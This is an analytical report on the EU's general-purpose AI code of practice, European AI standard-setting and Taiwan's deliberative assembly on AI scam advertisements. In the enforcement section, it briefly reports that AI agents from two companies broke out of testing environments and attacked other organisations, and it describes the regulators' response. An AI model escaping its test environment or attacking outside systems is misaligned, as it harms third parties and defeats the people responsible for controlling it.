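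Rightsholders did better on what models produce. The third draft had replaced a prohibition on infringing uses with a promise of "reasonable efforts", but the final version restored the prohibition and included a commitment to technical safeguards. Companies must also respect paywalls, keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites and handle complaints from authors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Authors had wanted a title-by-title list of the works used in training but did not get one.

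Some of the additions that went against industry came in the second draft. The experts expanded the description of training data that companies must prepare for the authorities, including how they acquired the rights to it and how they deal with child abuse material. CSIS attributed this to the concerns of rightsholders and rights groups. The final version keeps a long documentation form, but the AI Office sees the completed form only if it requests it and states a legal basis. The experts had also cut the interval between reviews of the safety framework from a year to six months. CSIS warned that the Act contained no such timetable, and the interval went back to a year.

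Companies won slightly more of the changes in the table than their opponents did. Their wins were also more significant, because they removed a duty to check other people's data and a duty to assess discrimination in every case, while their opponents mostly restored or sharpened commitments. But the code still includes commitments to outside evaluation, which companies had argued went beyond the Act and would probably have removed if they had controlled the process.

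### Four months without a public draft

After participants commented on the third draft, the experts worked on the text for more than three months without publishing another version, while talks with providers, MEPs and others continued. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote at the end of June that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their article is an opinion piece, though Nemitz had been a principal adviser at the Commission until that year.

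Five MEPs from different parties later made a similar complaint to the Commission. They wrote that most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft", while nobody had consulted Parliament on late removals that weakened public transparency and risk assessment. "Reportedly" is weak support for such a serious charge, but the removals are real. The first draft strongly encouraged companies to publish their safety documents, while the final code asks only for a summary, and only if it helps to assess or limit systemic risks.

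These months gave companies leverage that the other participants lacked. The code was voluntary, so it needed companies to sign it. Meta had announced in February that it would not, and Google had cast doubt on whether it would. A civil society participant told the investigators that the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign". A company could make its signature depend on a clause without giving a reason that others could answer, so argument mattered little in this part of the process. Nemitz and Oueslati replied that the Commission was using less power than it had, because it could impose rules even if no company signed.

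Politics made that threat less credible. In February 2025 Virkkunen had promised that the code would bring no "extra burden". In late April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and urging a pause in applying the Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. It came six weeks after the third draft, so it can't explain the concessions in that draft, and the rules for model providers took effect on time. But the letter may have made the Commission more eager for American companies to sign by August.

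Critics had to decide whether to stay in the process. Reporters Without Borders left. Another organisation's representative told the investigators that staying would let officials "rubber stamp" the code, but that leaving might remove even the minimum protections. When the final text came out, Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", and the involvement of a thousand participants became part of the case for signing. Participation helped legitimise the code, but it also shaped the content, because the chairs had changed the text in response to people who could not sign it themselves.

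### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties took effect, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments that the code was adequate. Twenty-six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The speed of the approval and signing suggests that the largest companies and the Commission already knew they could accept the text when the experts delivered it.

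Meta refused to sign the code, as it had announced before the experts finished drafting it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act lets providers of less capable models skip the safety commitments but does not mention skipping the other two chapters. The Commission accepted xAI's choice but required it to show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Companies can therefore sign only the chapters they prefer.

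Signing the code brings no presumption of conformity, so the Commission still judges each case. But it has promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed can expect more questions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected after the code's publication that signing would still leave a company with a higher regulatory burden.

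Nemitz and Oueslati argue that refusing the code also carries a risk in American courts, where a judge might treat a company that ignored it as careless. Lawyers have said much the same about NIST's guidance, but the argument remains speculative.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

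On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, read them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a sign that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to meet its three chapters in another way. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions on systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. So in practice the Commission now judges Meta, as well as the signatories, against the code.

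The code's first serious test involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, their AI agents broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

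Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings are legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

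Even if the Commission wins that argument, it has few people to act on it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) suggests by its title that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. By October, the AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, one of the five MEPs who had protested about the final draft, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

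The drafting choices of 2025 add to the problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers still partly define what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and how much testing is enough. Under the code, each company writes its own safety framework and decides which risks it will accept. In an open letter in November, three non-profits similarly complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The experts had good reason to leave room for methods that were changing every few months, but this means a small enforcement team has to assess a different set of promises from each company.

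The European Commission has continued to explain the code without the thousand participants in its drafting. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment to assign responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. The report includes a detailed checklist that compliance officers may well follow closely, although no working group discussed it.

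### The missing energy figures

The Ombudsman's inquiry into the code concerns how providers report energy use. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, an annex to the Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. But under the code, a company that can't make an estimate because a supplier of computing power or hardware has not provided the necessary data may instead state what information is missing.

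Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who had also signed the protest about the final draft, asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could not amend the code, only decide whether it was adequate as a whole. In October 2025 Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption breached the law and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

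The Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the energy question, to clarify why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code, and to explain how it would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU by a formal act. She also asked for a first meeting by 20 March. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. The question about general validity is now largely moot, because Parliament and the Council abolished that formal act in a July 2026 amendment.

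If the Commission is right, nobody could correct a clause that conflicted with the law once the experts had finished. The participants had no vote, and the Commission and the AI Board could only accept or reject the code as a whole. Rejecting it over one line on energy would have been unreasonable, especially in the last three weeks before the duties applied. But the Commission had advised the chairs on the law throughout, so it had ample opportunity to raise the conflict earlier.

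The exemption may have a sensible origin, since a start-up that rents computers from a cloud company often can't find out how much electricity they used, though Parliament and the Council had already dealt with missing data by accepting estimates. The Commission has since paid for a study on how to measure AI's energy use. The AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years, so a revision in 2027 could settle the matter without an Ombudsman's decision, which would not bind the Commission.

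### A second code, on labelling

The AI Office used essentially the same procedure for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts again wrote drafts for a large group of participants to comment on, but this time there were two working groups, one for companies that make the systems and one for organisations that publish what the systems produce. The complaints about access to the first code do not appear to have led the office to redesign the process.

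Companies responded quite differently. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories. The rules behind the code, which took effect on 2 August 2026, also apply to far more organisations, since any publisher of a deepfake has to disclose it. Signing is also cheaper, because labelling an image costs a company much less than letting outsiders test its newest model for months before release.

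## The European committee writing AI standards

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act relies on technical standards. The Commission has asked two private associations to write them, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). This method is slower than the one used for general-purpose models, where thirteen experts wrote the code in less than a year. The associations' members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 the two associations created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which had more than 200 registered experts by early 2025.

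In October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's first request, the first JTC 21 standard, which covers quality management inside companies, gained legal effect under the Act. The standards meant to settle how accurate a system must be, or how thoroughly its maker must check for bias, were still missing in early December. Large technology companies lost the main argument over the first standard, but the industry as a whole benefited greatly from the committee's slowness, because lawmakers cited the missing standards when they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

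### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard normally goes through seven stages.

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request. The first one on AI dates from May 2023. A new version followed in 2025, and in it the European Commission asked for detailed specifications for Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the Act, which contain most of the duties on high-risk systems.
2. A working group of experts drafts the text by consensus. National bodies nominate the experts, who speak in the group for themselves or their employers.
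3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments from anyone interested.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the national bodies sell it.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request.
7. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

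The presumption of conformity begins only at the seventh stage. Without a cited standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide for itself what counts as an "appropriate" check for bias and hope that the authorities agree. Once a standard is cited, the company can follow the listed steps, and an authority that finds the result inadequate has to explain why. Makers of systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data gain even more, because they need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied cited standards.

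European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into the committee with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that following a harmonised standard is voluntary but can in practice be the only way to show compliance. She also cited two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them, and that the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring".

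Until now, harmonised standards have mostly dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, where engineers can set a limit and test for it. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and there is no agreed figure for how much bias is too much. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A standard that lists steps for detecting bias may not require a company to reach any particular result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company could tick every box and its system might still cause the harm. Singapore's Veritas consortium, by contrast, produced a number that people could dispute.

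### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21. Under their code of conduct, experts who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. The Bank of England's AI Consortium has a similar rule, but the Bank names the consortium's members and their employers.

Two groups have tried to count the committee's members by the interests they represent, and they reached nearly opposite results.

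| | Corporate Europe Observatory, early 2025 | JTC 21's own questionnaire, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted | A group that campaigns against corporate lobbying | The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which a trade unionist chairs |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other websites for people who say they take part, or whom others name | Questions about nationality, gender and the interests that members represent |
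| People covered | 143 | Not public |
| Result | Companies and consultancies 55 per cent, academia and think tanks 16 per cent, civil society 9 per cent | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together more than half |
| Where to check it | The group published its method | On an online platform for committee members |

The questionnaire result comes from the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026, which gives no exact percentages and no response rate.

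Both results could be correct, because the shares depend heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies, which together make up its 55 per cent. A self-employed consultant who filled in the committee's questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". If all 24 had done so, 62 per cent of the same 143 people would have counted as not representing companies.

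The groups also counted different people. The campaigners found at most about 70 per cent of the registered experts. Their method would have missed anyone who does not mention the committee online, and consultants looking for clients have good reason to. The questionnaire may have had the opposite bias, since experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer questions about it. The two counts were only a few months apart, so turnover is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

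The Commission has relied on different accounts of the committee's makeup at different times. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this natural for highly technical work. In February 2026, it cited the questionnaire. It holds no official statistics on membership, and the member list available to its officials gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

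Most likely, company employees are the largest single group but fewer than half, and consultants make up the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory was right to ask whom the consultants work for, although it had no evidence that all 24 served large companies.

The national committees matter more for the final vote, and several publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4 per cent of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. These figures are more reliable than either count of JTC 21 because they come from the bodies' own membership lists.

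Membership is also a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

### The price of a seat

A company that wants to take part joins a national standards body, pays the membership fee and asks to join its delegation. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that collecting colleagues' comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

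The EU tries to compensate for this. A 2012 regulation gives four kinds of interest a right to take part in European standard-setting, and the Commission funds one organisation for each. The grants in the table are yearly averages from the Commission's figures.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
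| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Seems mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups |

The grants cover these organisations' work on all European standards, not just AI. The Commission cites its own 2025 evaluation, which found that EU money offsets most of their costs but that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills still hold them back.

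The EU also pays for individual experts. One funding scheme, StandICT.eu, lists a grant recipient on its *Artificial intelligence* page as convenor for the quality management standard. Groups outside the four have also sent experts, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Most forums in London, Washington or Singapore offered far less, and NIST's consortium charged its members a fee.

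The four organisations have no vote. They can persuade a working group while it is drafting, but the national bodies decide whether to adopt the result. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, wanted to wait for the votes before deciding whether their work mattered.

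### One employer, several countries

National delegations are meant to represent countries, but a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. While a small German firm can send someone to DIN, the German body, Google can send people to DIN, France's AFNOR and several others, and each national committee then sends its position to the European level.

Dornier recalled seeing an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands in apparent agreement and turned out to have the same line manager. In a committee that works by consensus, such agreement can matter more than a formal majority, because a chair who hears the same view from seven delegations will reasonably conclude that it has wide support.

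Microsoft's involvement is the best documented. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees on the committee, and reported that Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. One was Ireland's, which hosted a plenary meeting with Microsoft at the company's Dublin office in February 2024. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

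Heads of delegation have to present the position that their national committee agreed, so they can't simply vote as their employers wish. But they can choose how hard to press that position, when to ask a question and when to let a point drop. These choices wouldn't show in the committee's minutes, even if it published them.

Consultants are harder to trace. According to the campaigners' sources, participants learn only an expert's name and country. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Some sources suspected that large companies hire consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. They named no example, but the secrecy makes the suspicion nearly impossible to disprove, which also hurts honest consultants.

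### From ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to run a quality management system with written procedures for designing and testing the product, handling data, watching for problems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, had already published a worldwide standard on a similar subject in December 2023. This was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. A person who sat on both the worldwide and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that US interests and large technology companies pushed hard to adopt it for Article 17. Adopting it would have suited any company that sells in many countries and wants to follow one set of rules. It would also have been quick, as CEN had taken over 35 per cent of its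 existing standards directly from ISO.

Experts on JTC 21 objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations, while the Act regulates products. The Commission objected that risk in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the company discovers that its hiring software rejects qualified applicants over 50 more often than younger ones. If managers treat this as a risk to the organisation, they can weigh the possible cost of lawsuits and lost customers against the cost of fixing the software, whereas a definition based on risk to the applicants makes the lost jobs themselves the problem. The difference is smaller in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess a system's effects on individuals. But the expert who sat on both committees thought the ISO definition would have let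 companies balance profit against human rights.

In May 2024 the AI Office indicated that the worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fully match the Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European text.

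The European draft of October 2025, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows the compromise. The committee took many definitions from ISO's common template for management standards and adapted some. For example, it kept ISO's core wording for "interested party" but added notes to include people affected by an AI system and bodies that protect fundamental rights. It also wrote explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An annex matches each clause to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows that worldwide standard can see what else it has to do.

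The draft's procedures for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights are in an annex that the committee marked "informative", meaning it contains guidance rather than requirements. A company could therefore choose not to consult job applicants' representatives, for example, unless another clause or law requires it.

The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost on the central point, although they kept much of its vocabulary. Their size and experience didn't help them, because the Commission had announced that it would not accept ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC worked on the new standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. ANEC and the Commission wanted similar things, so it is hard to say how much ANEC would have achieved alone.

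CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. So a company that follows EN 18286 can already rely on the presumption of conformity, but only for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The presumption doesn't cover whether the company's software is accurate or fair.

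iTeh Standards records the "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026, almost six months before the due date, but the entry doesn't show whether the national bodies held a separate vote or let their support at the enquiry stage count as approval. The difference matters because of a decision CEN and CENELEC made in October 2025.

### Fewer people and fewer steps

The standards were originally due in April 2025, but none had reached public enquiry by that autumn. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met between 14 and 16 October and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures.

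The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

There are good reasons to object to both changes. Consumer groups and unions have no vote, so their best chance to influence a standard is to argue in the working group while the text is still being written. Under the new procedure, they see those six drafts only after others have nearly finished them. The "already active" requirement also favours organisations that can afford to attend every meeting, although both ANEC's and Microsoft's experts could meet it.

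The second change is riskier. For example, a disability group might point out during the enquiry that a testing procedure ignores people who use screen readers. Under the shortened procedure, the group could get its answer too late to help the people it represents, because CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the flaw, the Commission could cite it, and companies could rely on it until a corrected version came out.

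CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations, and that the enquiry would stay open to all stakeholders. They added that no earlier European work on AI standards had drawn such wide participation. They have a fair point about drafting, since a group of 200 is too large to write a text together. The Commission can also still refuse to cite a flawed text, so at least one check remains without the vote.

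A delay would also have left companies without standards, guessing what the Act requires, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. This is a better reason for using a small drafting group than for publishing a text before dealing with the comments, because answering serious comments usually takes months, not years.

The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026. The draft of EN 18286 was ready for the enquiry that same month, so it was not among the delayed standards. In early December 2026, none of the six delayed standards appeared to have been published. According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, on the government's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. The published standards include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, which do not help anyone show that a hiring system is legal.

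### The delay becomes law

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking these dates to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package.

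That link would have given some members of JTC 21 a conflict of interest, because companies that make high-risk systems would have been helping to write the standards whose completion triggered their own duties. The Commission included final dates of December 2027 and August 2028, after which the rules would apply anyway. Parliament and the Council then removed the link and made those dates fixed. This was safer, because a slow committee can no longer affect the date, but it also gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, regardless of when the standards are finished.

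The late standards helped to justify the postponement, so it matters why they were late. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the committee because they preferred to do the work at ISO. The best-known delay does not fit that theory very well, because the companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 were asking for a text that already existed, and its opponents spent the year resisting it. The companies may have prolonged the argument once they saw they might lose, but nobody has published evidence of that.

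The Commission caused part of the delay. It sent its first request more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee began writing standards for a law that was still changing. It issued the request that matched the final law only around the time the first deadline expired. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their review probably improved the drafts, but it also gave the committee more work.

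If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which bring the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It had used a comparable power to put pressure on the companies negotiating the code for general-purpose models, but for high-risk systems it asked legislators for more time.

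Late standards were a real problem for companies, but they did not make a 16-month delay inevitable. The Commission was trying to reduce the burden of EU digital rules in general, and the missing standards gave it a respectable reason to start with the AI Act. Because of the delay, the high-risk rules will not protect someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

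In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's experts, and requested the agendas and minutes of the working group writing the quality management standard. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive the minutes directly and did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. The statement about the minutes was at best literally true. The Commission had written in January that the committee uploads its minutes to an online platform after each meeting, and it later told the Ombudsman that five AI Office officials could open the committee's folders there. Officials could read the minutes, but because the Commission did not "hold" them, nobody could request them under EU transparency law. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the refusal.

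The group had already complained to the Ombudsman in July, and Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing the experts' employers and the minutes, making consultants name their clients, and doing more to balance the interests represented.

The Commission rejected most of this in its reply. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the court rulings on public access to the law do not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

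The last argument is the weakest, because those rules did not keep industry out of the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI, where companies held 23 seats. The argument from commercial interests is better, because CEN and CENELEC's members earn part of their income by selling standards and might lose customers if drafts were free, though this doesn't explain why the public can't see a list of employers. The Commission had earlier cited data protection as a reason to withhold the list, but several national bodies already publish theirs.

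The argument about legal effect is correct, but under it the public would have a right to see the text only after the chance to change it had passed. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the judges had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to documents about the process. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

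The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to meaningful review and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters for measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

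The evidence supports the finding on review. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, examined every draft in 2025 and has seven officials registered as observers on the committee. The evidence on participation is less convincing because the Commission's best evidence is a questionnaire that the public cannot read.

The inquiry changed how the Commission describes its role. In January 2025 it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting, and confirmed that it must monitor the process in detail. It still maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the standards follow the law. Anjinho had said from the start that she would publish the reply. It contains most of what outsiders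 know about the questionnaire, the grants and the officials who attend the meetings, but the committee's members and minutes remain secret.

DIN sells the German edition of the finished standard, EN 18286, from €149.80 (DIN 2026). The Commission accepts that the 2024 ruling requires it to disclose standards that form part of EU law, so since October anyone should have been able to ask it for a copy. A trade unionist checking what the standard requires of an employer's software supplier may still find it easier to buy a copy than to request one.

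## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on AI-made scam advertisements

In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random mobile numbers to recruit people for an online discussion of how large platforms should deal with false and AI-generated content. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people took part. Less than four months later, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires companies such as Meta to verify their advertisers. By contrast, anyone who wants to help write Europe's AI standards needs spare time, travel money and usually an employer who will pay.

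The official record supports only a small part of what Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has since told audiences about the assembly. Tang says that the members discussed scam advertisements in which criminals use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) to make a celebrity appear to recommend an investment, and that the assembly produced the law. But the assembly's subject was much wider, its published survey results include no question about advertisements, and the government had already planned or passed much of what Tang credits to the assembly.

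### Who answered the text message

The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used deliberative polling, a kind of citizens' assembly in which members fill in a questionnaire before and after the discussion.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 1,760 people sent valid replies, fewer than one in 100 of those invited. The organisers chose participants from these to match the population by sex, age and place of residence. They also wanted the views of digital-sector workers, who filled 12 of the 44 groups.

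Choosing participants by lottery prevents companies from buying seats, but the people who reply to such a message are rarely typical. Matching by age, sex and region did not correct for this. About 88 per cent of the participants had a college education or more, and 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work, compared with the organisers' target of 54 per cent. The assembly therefore included few people who are less at home online and perhaps easier to deceive there.

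### Software in the chair

Seven scholars had reviewed the reading material in February. The organisers wrote the policy options and the arguments for and against each.

The members met in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform. Software chaired the discussions, managing the speaking order and each person's time, prompting quiet members to speak, and producing a live transcript. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. Members rated the platform 8.12 out of 10 for equal participation and 7.56 for ensuring that groups considered opposing views.

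It is less clear whether AI also summarised the discussion. Tang has said that a language model combined ideas from 45 rooms into one package, which the members voted on. The ministry's report describes only the two questionnaires, and no package or vote on one. In a conversation soon after the event, published on archive.tw, a speaker describing the assembly said that the raw data "may also be AI analyzed, actually, now that I think of it". This remark suggests that the speaker's software had not already written the package.

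### Support for almost everything

Members rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted any score of 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | -2.5 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break information standards | 86.9% | -4.9 |
| Government should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | -1.0 |
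| Government should heavily fine platforms that damage information integrity through AI | 85.5% | -4.4 |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | -3.2 |
| Government should make platforms suspend AI systems that break the standards | 83.5% | -6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose their content algorithms | 55.6% | -27.5 |

At least seven in ten members agreed both that the government should bear the main responsibility and that the platforms should, so the high figures are a poor guide to what members would have chosen if forced to pick one. Most of the support also existed before the discussions began. The best evidence of deliberation is in the last row, where more than a quarter of the members dropped their support for a demand that sounds attractive at first. The ministry did not explain the drop.

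Tang has described a different set of proposals, in which platforms would be liable for everything a scam victim loses and the government would slow down connections to platforms that don't comply. According to Tang, more than 85 per cent approved the whole set. The published results contain no question on liability to victims, slower connections or verifying advertisers. The 85 per cent figure may come from the questions on responsibility and fines.

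Members may still have raised these ideas in their groups, but the group transcripts do not appear to be public. Soon after the assembly, Tang told visiting students that participants broadly favoured digital signatures and more oversight where people use money to gain influence, such as in advertising, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*.

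### What the companies said

On 17 April Tang put three of the members' demands to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: label AI-generated content and cite sources, suspend accounts that persistently deceive people, and visibly mark images and videos as AI-made. The Ministry of Digital Affairs published a transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Outsiders can therefore read each company's replies, which they can't do for the EU code's workshops with model providers.

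The companies mostly described what they were already doing. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun requiring YouTube creators to disclose realistic AI-made content, but it wanted to give them time before introducing penalties. OpenAI pointed out that users can remove its image labels by taking a screenshot. Meta's representative insisted that AI-made content is not harmful in itself, and postponed answering a question about marking AI-made advertisements. Microsoft sent its answers later because its technology chief was travelling. Nobody discussed verifying all advertisers or compensating victims.

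The citizens met for one afternoon, and the harder bargaining happened outside the assembly. A deputy minister said platform operators wanted about a year to update their systems for signed advertisements, according to the Taipei Times' *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system*. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has also said it communicated with the platforms several times while drafting the law and its detailed rules.

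### From the assembly to the Act

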